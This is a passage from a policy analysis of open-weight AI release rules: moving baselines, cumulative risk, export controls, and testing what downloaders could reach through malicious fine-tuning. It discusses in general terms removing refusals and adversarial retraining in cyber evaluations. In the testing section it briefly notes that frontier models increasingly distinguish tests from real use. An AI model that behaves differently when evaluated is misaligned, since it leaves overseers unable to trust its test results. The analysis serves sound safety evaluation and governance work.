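Once the closed frontier has passed the threshold, an open model's distance from it no longer shows whether the open model is dangerous. With the threshold at 60 and the best closed model at 66, a new open model that can reach 64 is almost level with the frontier and gets standardised tests. If the best closed model scores 80 a year later, an open model that can reach 64 might count as well below the frontier and get simplified tests, even though it is still above the threshold. It would be just as useful to attackers as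 before, because they can't get the improved closed model. The three levels also aren't defined with figures, so it is unclear whether a model four to seven months behind would count as well below.

The scheme is only part of the framework, which also sets red lines that no release may cross, however it compares with other models. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison at the time of release doesn't settle how much harm could follow. The scheme would fit the red lines better if the amount of testing depended on how close a model is to them, and if the closed frontier served as a guide only while that frontier is safely below them.

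They also recommend new tests whenever a developer changes the release mode. A developer that moves from a hosted service to published weights can't rely on a comparison made for the hosted service, because publication also gives the model to people the service could have refused.

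## Small increases across successive releases

A developer can correctly find that its model is only slightly more capable than the best existing open model, and so can each developer after it. If each uses the latest release as its baseline, every release can meet the standard while the total increase in capability grows large, and no developer has to justify that total.

### Five releases

Suppose a well-funded team can reach 62 on the danger scale with the best open model, and a regulator permits any release that raises this figure by no more than three points. Five developers then release models one after another, each scoring two points above the last. The final column again assumes that expected harm doubles with every five points.

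| Release | Highest score after alteration | Gain on the previous model | Gain on the starting level | Expected harm compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 62 | – | – | 1.0 |
| First | 64 | 2 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Second | 66 | 2 | 4 | 1.7 |
| Third | 68 | 2 | 6 | 2.3 |
| Fourth | 70 | 2 | 8 | 3.0 |
| Fifth | 72 | 2 | 10 | 4.0 |

Every release passes with a point to spare. Yet the regulator would have refused the fifth model if it had come first. With a limit of $m$ points per release, the best score after $n$ releases can be as high as

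$$R_n = R_0 + nm$$

so the rule puts no limit on the total. At three points each, the five releases could have added fifteen. A percentage limit gives compound growth. If each release may add a third to expected harm, five releases can multiply it by more than four.

Measurement error makes the steps even harder to see. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* notes that some of its tests have confidence intervals several points wide, which makes it hard to tell whether two models are equally capable. Each of the five developers could therefore honestly report no significant difference, even if each model is really two points better than the one before. Only someone who compared the last model with the first would clearly see the ten-point gap.

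Gradual release does have an advantage over a sudden ten-point jump, because defenders can adapt after each step. If they adapt fast enough, the total risk may not grow. But the result under the three-point rule is the same whether the five releases take six months or ten years, so the rule doesn't account for whether defenders have had time to adapt.

### From consensus to warning

In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review backed by governments, described a high-level consensus on judging the risks of openness by marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still treats marginal risk as one way to evaluate open releases, but adds that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases into a substantial total, even if each one looks acceptable.

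*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warned in February 2025 that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. It called comparing each open release with the previous one a "slippery slope". Nobody can withdraw published weights, so a baseline made up of open models can rise but not fall.

OpenAI gave a similar warning in its gpt-oss study, although the study relied partly on marginal risk to support the release. Because the company could do little about the model once it was public, it gave more weight to the comparison with existing technology than it had in earlier releases. But the researchers also wanted developers to consider absolute risk, since a series of open releases could push the frontier to High or Critical levels without any clear jump. They thought even small open models might reach High if progress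 continued at a similar pace.

Tse and colleagues repeat the warning and ask developers to review periodically whether cumulative trends have changed the appropriate threshold for release. None of these documents measures how much an actual series of open releases has raised the danger. The arithmetic doesn't depend on such a measurement, but regulators would need one to judge how urgently to act on it.

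### When a rival will publish anyway

A developer whose model fails the test can reply that blocking its release would achieve little, because a rival will release an equally capable one. Tse and colleagues accept a version of this argument, saying that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. The argument is much weaker when the rival's model has been predicted but doesn't yet exist.

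Suppose the regulator considers the next 24 months. If the developer publishes now, attackers have the model for all 24. If the regulator refuses and a rival is certain to publish an equal model three months later, attackers have that model for 21. Refusal therefore delays attackers by three months. Defenders may be able to use that time to repair software, but honest users also go without the model until the rival publishes.

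Rivals' plans are rarely certain, however. Let $p$ be the chance that the rival publishes an equal model in three months, and assume that otherwise nobody publishes one within the period. If the developer refuses to publish, attackers can expect to have such a model for $21p$ months. At $p = 80\%$ that is 16.8 months, 30% less than if the developer had published. Two thirds of the reduction comes from the one case in five in which the rival does not publish. Refusal can therefore considerably reduce the time attackers can expect to have such a model, even when a rival will probably release one.

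The relevant $p$ is also the one that applies if the regulator refuses the release. Two developers with finished models might each cite the other's plans as a reason to allow release. If the regulator accepts both arguments, both models come out, and each developer's forecast proves correct only because the regulator accepted it. If refusing the first developer would lead the second to hold back too, $p$ might fall from 80% to 40%, and the expected exposure to 8.4 months. The argument is stronger when the rival is outside the regulator's jurisdiction and would publish regardless.

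Once the rival's weights are public, its reasons for publishing no longer affect how much harm a second model would add, but they still matter to the rule. Suppose the regulator excuses any model within three points of one already public. A developer could use a rival at 72 to excuse a model at 75, and the next developer could use that one to excuse a model at 78. This would recreate the moving baseline. To prevent this, the regulator should measure the tolerance from the last model that passed without being excused.

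The two models also have to be equal after downloaders modify them, and equal scores at release don't show that they are. If the rival filtered dangerous knowledge out of its training data and the new developer did not, a downloader could get more of that knowledge from the new model.

### Rules that move with the best open model

Some rules already depend on the best open model, mostly in how strictly they treat closed ones. The clearest example is the US Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, of January 2025, which introduced the first American export controls on AI models. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations.

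According to *The Parting Blow*, an account by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the rule did not control published weights or any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. The limit would therefore have risen as developers published more advanced models. If somebody had published a model trained with 3×10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2×10²⁶ would no longer have needed a licence. Controlled weights were also subject to security requirements, according to the unofficial copy of the rule in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Data centres that held them under the rule's special authorisations had to keep them on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through any interface.

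The reason for the exemption was that guarding a closed model achieves little if people can download a better one. But the rule compared models by the number of operations used to train them, not by their tested ability, so a large, badly trained open model could have exempted a smaller closed one that was more dangerous. The open model's developer would have needed no licence to publish it, so one company could have relaxed the controls on many others.

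The rule also allowed a lot of extra training on closed models derived from open ones. ArentFox Schiff explains that it controlled such a model only if the extra training exceeded 2.5×10²⁵ operations or 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. If the most advanced open model had taken 3×10²⁶ operations, the limit would have been 7.5×10²⁵, or about $104 million of retraining at the chip speed and $2 rental price used earlier.

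The AI Diffusion Rule never took full effect. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. Its export-control bureau, BIS, planned a regulation to formalise this. The law firm Pillsbury warned that companies might still face some legal exposure until then, because the limitation period is five years. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a blog post from Chemical Facility Security News, reports that BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March. At that point, the AI Diffusion Rule was apparently unenforced but not formally repealed.

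The European Code of Practice contains a similar exemption that compares capabilities instead of training operations. Its safety and security chapter requires developers to protect a model against theft unless it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption doesn't specify how to compare capabilities. A closed model might be weaker than the best open one overall but better at virology, and someone planning a biological attack would still have a reason to steal it. It would be safer to require that the open model be at least as capable in every field where the Code identifies a serious risk.

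The Code also has a lighter route for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which can excuse the developer from independent outside evaluation. The new model must not score higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin, and the developer must not foresee materially different risks. The developer can disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk. The baseline does not automatically move with each release, because the reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared or have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result. A later model that took the lighter route therefore cannot serve as the reference for the next one.

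In its 2024 report, the NTIA recommended auditing certain closed models, especially those more capable than the best open ones, partly because the abilities of today's closed models indicate what open models may do later. As open models improve, fewer closed ones qualify for this priority.

Some company policies have let developers relax their safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker ones. To do this under its 2025 framework, OpenAI had to confirm that the risk had really changed and that its adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and it had to stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's policy at the time went further in one respect, because Anthropic might have lowered its safeguards when a rival was only about to pass a dangerous level. The stated reason was that Anthropic itself would add little to the risk.

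If two companies both made OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival, they would not undercut each other. But a third company that made no such promise could still set a very low minimum for protection. And if every developer reasons that its own addition is small, their safeguards can weaken in the same way the five releases raised the open frontier.

### Rating the open model by what people can make of it

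Judging open models by reachable capability raises the best open model's rating, so more closed models fall below it. If the assessor still rates closed models as before, the stricter standard for open models loosens the rules for closed ones.

In the example of the European security exemption, the best open model scores 48 as released and 62 after alteration. A closed model scores 58 in its developer's tests, but could score 70 if someone stole the weights and retrained them.

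| | Open model as released (48) | Open model after alteration (62) |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model as hosted (58) | Security duties apply | Exempt |
| Closed model after theft and alteration (70) | Security duties apply | Security duties apply |

The developer is exempt only if the assessor alters the open model and leaves the closed one as it is. But the duty to guard a model exists because of thieves, who can retrain stolen weights just as downloaders can retrain published ones. The assessor should therefore compare 70 with 62, and the developer should have to keep guarding its model.

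After the five releases, the best open model reaches 72, and the closed model at 70 becomes exempt even on the like-for-like comparison. Exempting it from protection against theft is defensible, since a thief would gain little. The exemption would not justify dropping tests of the closed model or the filters on its hosted service, because the provider can still prevent some misuse of its own product.

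The NTIA's audit priority has the same problem. The closed model, rated at 58, no longer seems worth auditing as an early warning when the open model is rated at 62. But if a future open model resembles the closed one, people will alter that model too, and the altered version may be rated at 70. An audit meant to forecast the danger from open weights should therefore include an altered version of the closed model.

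Judging models by reachable capability would also make company clauses on relaxing safeguards apply sooner. A rival's open model might be below a dangerous level when released but above it after retraining, and downloaders could remove its refusals. It would then count as a dangerous system with almost no safeguards, the situation OpenAI's clause described. That description would be accurate, but it would give every closed developer an earlier reason to relax its safeguards. The clause should at least require evidence that people blocked by the developer's own safeguards could get equivalent help from the altered model.

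The stricter standard would have had very little effect under the AI Diffusion Rule, because the rule counted operations. For a model trained with 3×10²⁶ operations, the reference downloader's $10 million buys only about 2.4% more training. Retraining could raise such a model from 45 to 64 on the danger scale while hardly moving the export limit. The rule would have avoided the widening of exemptions only because it did not measure danger.

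### Fixing the baseline, the ceiling or the total

A regulator can stop small increases from accumulating in at least three ways: compare every new model with what was available on a fixed date, set an absolute ceiling, or limit the total increase over a period with a cumulative budget. The next table applies each remedy to the five releases, assuming they all fall within two years.

| Release | Fixed baseline of 62, limit of 3 points | Ceiling at 60 | Ceiling at 70 | Budget of 6 points in two years |
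|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (64) | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes, 4 left |
| Second (66) | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes, 2 left |
| Third (68) | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes, none left |
| Fourth (70) | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Fifth (72) | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The fixed baseline needs the smallest change to a marginal-risk rule, because the regulator keeps the same comparison and only stops updating it. But the capability people can reach with old weights rises as fine-tuning and scaffolds improve. Testers who applied today's methods to the baseline model might get a score of 67 instead of 62, and the second release would then pass again even though the baseline model was the same. The regulator therefore has to fix both the model and the score people could reach with it using the methods available on the chosen date.

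A fixed date also becomes outdated. Better defences might make 66 tolerable in five years, and the regulator would then have to choose a new baseline. If it used the best model on the market, it would approve all the growth in capability since the last date at once.

An absolute ceiling avoids this because it doesn't depend on what others publish. Tse and colleagues' red lines are ceilings of this kind. But the level is hard to choose. A ceiling at 60 would block the first release even though a model at 62 is already public, while a ceiling at 70 would let expected harm more than double before blocking any release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* suggests leaving a margin for open weights, for example by setting the limit halfway to human expert performance. It also recommends further testing whenever a confidence interval overlaps the threshold. Under a ceiling of 70, a model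 measured at 68, give or take four points, would therefore need more tests before it could be cleared.

A cumulative budget controls the speed of change, which neither of the other remedies does directly. Six points every two years might give defenders time to adapt. But because the budget renews, on its own it permits unlimited growth at a steady rate. It also rewards developers for publishing before others use up the budget, which encourages the haste it is supposed to prevent. If a foreign developer publishes a model at 68, the budget is used up before any domestic company has released anything.

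An absolute ceiling, with a margin for later improvement, seems the best basis for deciding whether to release a model. The regulator could make a narrow exception for a model that gives no class of downloaders more than they can already get from a model that is public, not merely expected. An excused model should never change the ceiling or become the reference for another exception. The budget is more useful as a trigger for review. Once open models have gained six points in two years, the regulator would have to check whether defences have kept up before approving any more releases.

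The periodic review that Tse and colleagues recommend could serve this purpose, but they don't specify which way cumulative trends should move the threshold. Evidence of better vaccines or faster software repair is a reason to raise it, but the existing circulation of more capable models is not, because the threshold would then be a moving baseline that is updated less often.

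## Testing and proving what a downloader could reach

A limit on the capability a downloader could reach is useful only if somebody can tell whether a model is below it. Testers can show that a model exceeds the limit by getting it to do so once, but showing that it stays below is much harder, because somebody else might succeed where they failed.

### One success against many failures

In July 2026, British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. That one success showed that Kimi K3 could do it, at least against a network with no active defenders.

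The testers could easily have missed this. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is

$$(1-p)^n$$

so a model that succeeds one time in ten still fails ten times in a row in 35% of such tests. Conversely, ten straight failures are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a success rate of up to 26%. It takes about 300 to bring that limit down to 1%. This would not be expensive. AISI estimates that one run on the same network costs $46 with GLM-5.2, so 300 runs would cost about $14,000.

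But those 300 failures would cover only one way of using the model. A better scaffold, more time or further training might give a different result. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 solved 105 of the 869 hacking tasks in ExploitGym with a two-hour limit and 130 with a six-hour limit.

Failures are also hard to interpret. When a model stalls partway through an attack, AISI can't tell just from how far it got whether the model lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. A downloader might fix the second problem with better software. Tse and colleagues add that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a poor score may not reflect a model's full ability.

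Testers have to check successes too, because a model may look up an answer instead of working it out. To prevent this, Z.AI removed version-control records and blocked most websites during one of its cyber tests. Other people can still inspect and repeat a success, which they can't do with attempts that were never made.

A failed test is some evidence that a model is below the threshold. How much depends on how likely the testers were to succeed if success was possible. Suppose a regulator initially sees a 30% chance that the reference downloader could get a model over the threshold, and let $s$ be the chance that the testers would then have managed it too. If they fail, the regulator's estimate should fall to

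$$\frac{0.3(1-s)}{0.3(1-s)+0.7}$$

The estimate falls to 15% if the testers are excellent ($s$ = 60%). If they are weak ($s$ = 10%), it falls only to 28%, and the regulator has learned almost nothing from the test. A regulator could estimate $s$ by giving the testers models with deliberately hidden abilities and counting how often they bring them out.

Tse and colleagues write that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on worst-case behaviour, while tests that tamper with the weights give "tighter upper bounds". Tampering gives an upper bound only if the testers are at least as skilled and persistent as the downloaders they imitate. Otherwise, it gives a higher lower bound, which is an improvement but doesn't prove that the model is safe.

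### What outside testers have measured

Government institutes regularly test open-weight models. The table shows which version they used in three recent cases.

| Test | Version | Timing | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | As released | After publication | Demonstrated capability |
| AISI on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, July 2026 | As released | After publication | Demonstrated capability |
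| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3, July 2026 | Hosted | Days before the planned publication | Demonstrated capability |

None of the three includes results for a retrained copy. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40% of the hacking challenges in the Cybench test, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. CAISI also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. These results help governments compare countries and developers, but a lag in months does not show how far a downloader could improve the model.

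The case of GLM-5.2 suggests that the difference can be large. In July, AISI warned that its set-up probably slightly underestimated the open models' maximum capability, because it had not tried special elicitation. In August, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement comes from further training. The score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The British and American testers had also measured GLM-5.2 at 24%, so the starting figure looks sound.

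GLM-5.3 shows that a test of GLM-5.2 as released was a poor guide to what a capable team could soon make from the same base. This doesn't contradict AISI, whose warning concerned its own set-up and not what months of training might add. It also doesn't show that the reference downloader could have done the same with $10 million, because Z.AI has the team that built the model and may have started from an earlier stage of the weights than the one it published. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the gains to more reinforcement learning and artificial training environments. Others can use these methods, but the cost is unclear.

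Z.AI writes that the model's cyber ability developed faster than expected. Outside testers know less about the model than Z.AI does, so its abilities will probably surprise them more often.

### Testing before publication

Once a model's weights are public, anyone with enough money can retrain it and measure the result, but by then a test can't prevent the release. CAISI, for example, published its findings on Kimi K2 Thinking on 12 December 2025, five weeks after the model came out.

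Late results can still prompt defenders to repair software and give regulators evidence for setting the margin on the next release. If a model is found after publication to be unacceptably dangerous, Tse and colleagues recommend a response by the wider ecosystem, including the platforms that host models and the companies that build on them. Neither late results nor this response can replace a finding made before release.

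Outsiders who test a model before its weights are out may have too little access. The way Kimi K3 was hosted limited the British and American testers to a selection of cyber tests, and AISI planned to run its usual tests once the weights were out. People who can only send requests to a hosted model can't retrain it unless its developer offers fine-tuning.

The developer can do the retraining itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because it has the weights, the training software and people who know the model. But it also has a commercial interest in a low score. METR's review of OpenAI's work showed that outsiders can find faults in such a test early enough to correct them.

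An audit with full access goes further, because outsiders get the weights and the model's internal states and can run their own attacks. Tse and colleagues consider this access necessary for open-weight models. Developers of closed models may refuse because an auditor's copy could leak. A developer that plans to publish the weights in a month has much less reason to refuse, but the auditor would still need good security in case the auditor concludes that the weights should stay private.

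Staged release gives the developer time to learn from real use. Casper and colleagues discuss offering a hosted fine-tuning service as one stage. A developer would normally screen the training data that customers submit, but at this stage it might deliberately leave the data unrestricted to observe realistic misuse while it still controls the model. This could produce direct evidence about reachable capability, but an attacker who knows that the weights will be released in two weeks can wait and work unobserved. Seeing no misuse during the trial is therefore weak evidence that nobody will misuse the weights, and the developer would still have to run its own attacks.

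### GLM-5.3 as a test case

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safety and security controls. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. The company also acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

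Z.AI confirms, in the guidelines it wrote with Concordia AI, that wider access came next and the weights last, once the safety evaluations were complete. Wider access must have begun quickly. SemiAnalysis (2026), quoting Z.AI's announcement, says the model was already available through Z.AI's hosted service and coding products while the weights were still private, and that an outside firm had scored it by 18 August. The weights are now on Hugging Face, where the record for *GLM-5.3* shows more than 440,000 downloads and no restriction on who may download them.

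The two-week delay gave security partners with early access time to start repairing flaws before attackers had the weights. Z.AI claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. The delay was also only half as long as the 20 business days that the European Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

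The case is weak evidence about a threshold. The model card gives detailed capability scores, including the cyber results that caused the delay, but no results from the safety evaluation. It does not mention a maliciously fine-tuned version or state what result would have stopped the release. Z.AI also announced the two-week schedule before the evaluation was over. The company could still have changed its mind, but outsiders cannot tell how close it came to doing so.

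The guidelines that Z.AI later co-wrote call worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". If Z.AI follows them, its next release should include the evidence missing from this one. GLM-5.3's release sequence is good if the developer retrains the model during the delay and publishes enough of the result for others to judge it.

### Can small developers afford this?

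A serious attempt to imitate a well-funded attacker costs millions of dollars, and one attempt may not be enough. Casper and colleagues write that testing every possible attack would take too much computing power to be practical. Even simple fine-tuning can vary in data, length and method, and a safeguard that survives one variation may fail against another. A university group that publishes a modest model could not pay for such tests. If the law required them, only large companies might be able to publish weights.

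One reply is to limit the duty to models near the frontier. Tse and colleagues restrict their guidelines to open-weight models whose abilities in risky fields approach or match the current best, partly to spare other open models. This protects most small developers. But once the frontier has passed the danger threshold, a model can trail the frontier and still be dangerous, so the duty should depend instead on how close a model is to the threshold.

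The tests can also start small. Suppose a model scores 30 on the danger scale after $10,000 of malicious fine-tuning and 32 after $100,000. The developer can conclude that it is probably far below 60 without spending $10 million. A model that scores 48 and then 53 needs the larger test, because its score is still rising quickly. A model might improve suddenly at a higher budget, but a developer could set a generous margin for that and still save most of the money.

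Shared facilities would help developers whose models do need the full test. Casper and colleagues call for common infrastructure and mention two public toolkits for tampering tests, though neither covers the full range of attacks. They also want research into which attacks are redundant, which would reduce the work required for every later test. A public laboratory could keep the necessary chips, datasets and specialists and lend them to one developer after another. It would have less reason than the developer to want a low score, and fewer people would need to learn how to make a model dangerous. Its main weakness would be delay, since a small company might lose its market while waiting for a place.

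The expense of testing for small developers is a good reason to vary the size of the test and share its cost, but a weak reason to exempt a model near the threshold. A small developer's model can do as much harm as a large company's model with the same abilities. Very cheap models near the threshold are harder to handle, because a developer that spent $2 million on distillation can't be expected to spend $10 million on testing. The public would have to pay for most of that test, or the model would have to stay on a hosted service until somebody did.

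### The American exemption

The US government has reportedly chosen to leave open-weight models out of its new testing programme. On 4 August 2026, the White House told leading American companies that the government would not test their Chinese rivals' open-weight models under the programme, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The report relies on unnamed people, and the framework was unpublished at the time. American developers' open-weight models are reportedly exempt too.

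The programme was voluntary under an executive order that President Trump signed in June, so it could not have forced a Chinese company to submit a model. The exemption also doesn't stop CAISI from downloading and testing published weights, as it has done before. The government mainly gives up an agreed way to get the weights before publication. That is a loss for American open-weight releases, whose developers might well have taken part. The exemption left out the models for which testing before release matters most, since a closed model's developer can still act on results that arrive after release.

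### Checks between rivals

Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argued in The Wire China in June 2026 that open-weight models are an unusually promising subject for cooperation between the United States and China, because researchers in either country can download a model and check whether it meets a shared standard. Neither government has to trust the other's laboratories or ask for access to its servers. Both governments also want open models to thrive and would suffer if a serious incident turned the public against these models. Loke and Casper propose starting with a working group of technical and policy experts, which could later develop common standards and perhaps red lines.

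The argument is convincing for claims that a model is dangerous. If American testers say that a Chinese model can write a working exploit after $100,000 of retraining, Chinese testers can repeat the work on the same weights, so a false accusation would be fairly easy to expose. But for that, the accuser has to share its method, which may amount to instructions for misuse. In biology especially, the two sides might have to exchange only test scores and broad descriptions, and they would then still need some trust.

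Claims that a model is safe are harder to check. If China reports that its testers failed to make a model dangerous, American testers can also try and fail, but neither government can tell from the other's result how hard its testers tried. The two governments could at least agree on the test and the budget in advance, then each run the test on the same weights.

All of this normally happens after publication. To check a model beforehand, one country would have to hand over unpublished weights or let in the other's testers, which brings back the problem of trust. The problem is smaller than for a closed model, because the developer plans to publish the weights soon. As a first step, the two countries could test models that are already public and use the results to agree on methods for later releases.

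### What a finding has to specify

A workable finding would be that a particular kind of team, with a particular budget, tried to get the model over a threshold and fell short by a certain amount. A developer can show this, but can't prove that nobody will ever succeed. The next table gives an example for an invented model and a threshold of 60.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Actor | A professional team with cybersecurity specialists that could not build a model at the threshold itself |
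| Budget | $10 million and six months of work |
| Date | Methods and prices expected up to two years after publication |
| Test | Refusals removed, further training on security data, the best public scaffold, 300 attempts on each simulated network |
| Result | 52 |
| Margin | 6 points for missed methods and later improvements |
| Who bears the doubt | The developer, until it has completed the test and the result plus the margin is below 60 |

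This model's result of 52 plus the margin of 6 gives 58, so it passes. If any of the other entries were missing, the number would mean little. A score of 52 from a team that spent $20,000 is much weaker evidence than the same score from one that spent $10 million. The date matters because findings become outdated. If the developer finished the test in January but published the weights in December, it should repeat the test with the methods available by then.

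The margin has to reflect the quality of the test as well as future progress. Testers who reliably bring out hidden abilities in practice models can justify a smaller margin than testers who often miss them. That gives developers a reason to hire good testers, even though good testers are more likely to produce a high score.

The last entry, the burden of proof, may decide more cases than the others. If a regulator has to prove that a model is dangerous before it can stop a release, a developer gains by testing as little as possible, because the absence of a success counts in its favour. If the developer has to remove every doubt, no model could pass. Until the developer has done what the rule requires, any doubt should therefore count against publication. After that, anyone who wants to block the release should have to show either a flaw in the test or a success that others can repeat within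 the stated budget.

If a test result is close but would be acceptable for a hosted model, the developer should still wait for a better test before releasing the weights. A developer that claims an exception because equally capable weights are already available should get it only if testing shows that the two models are equal after the same retraining.
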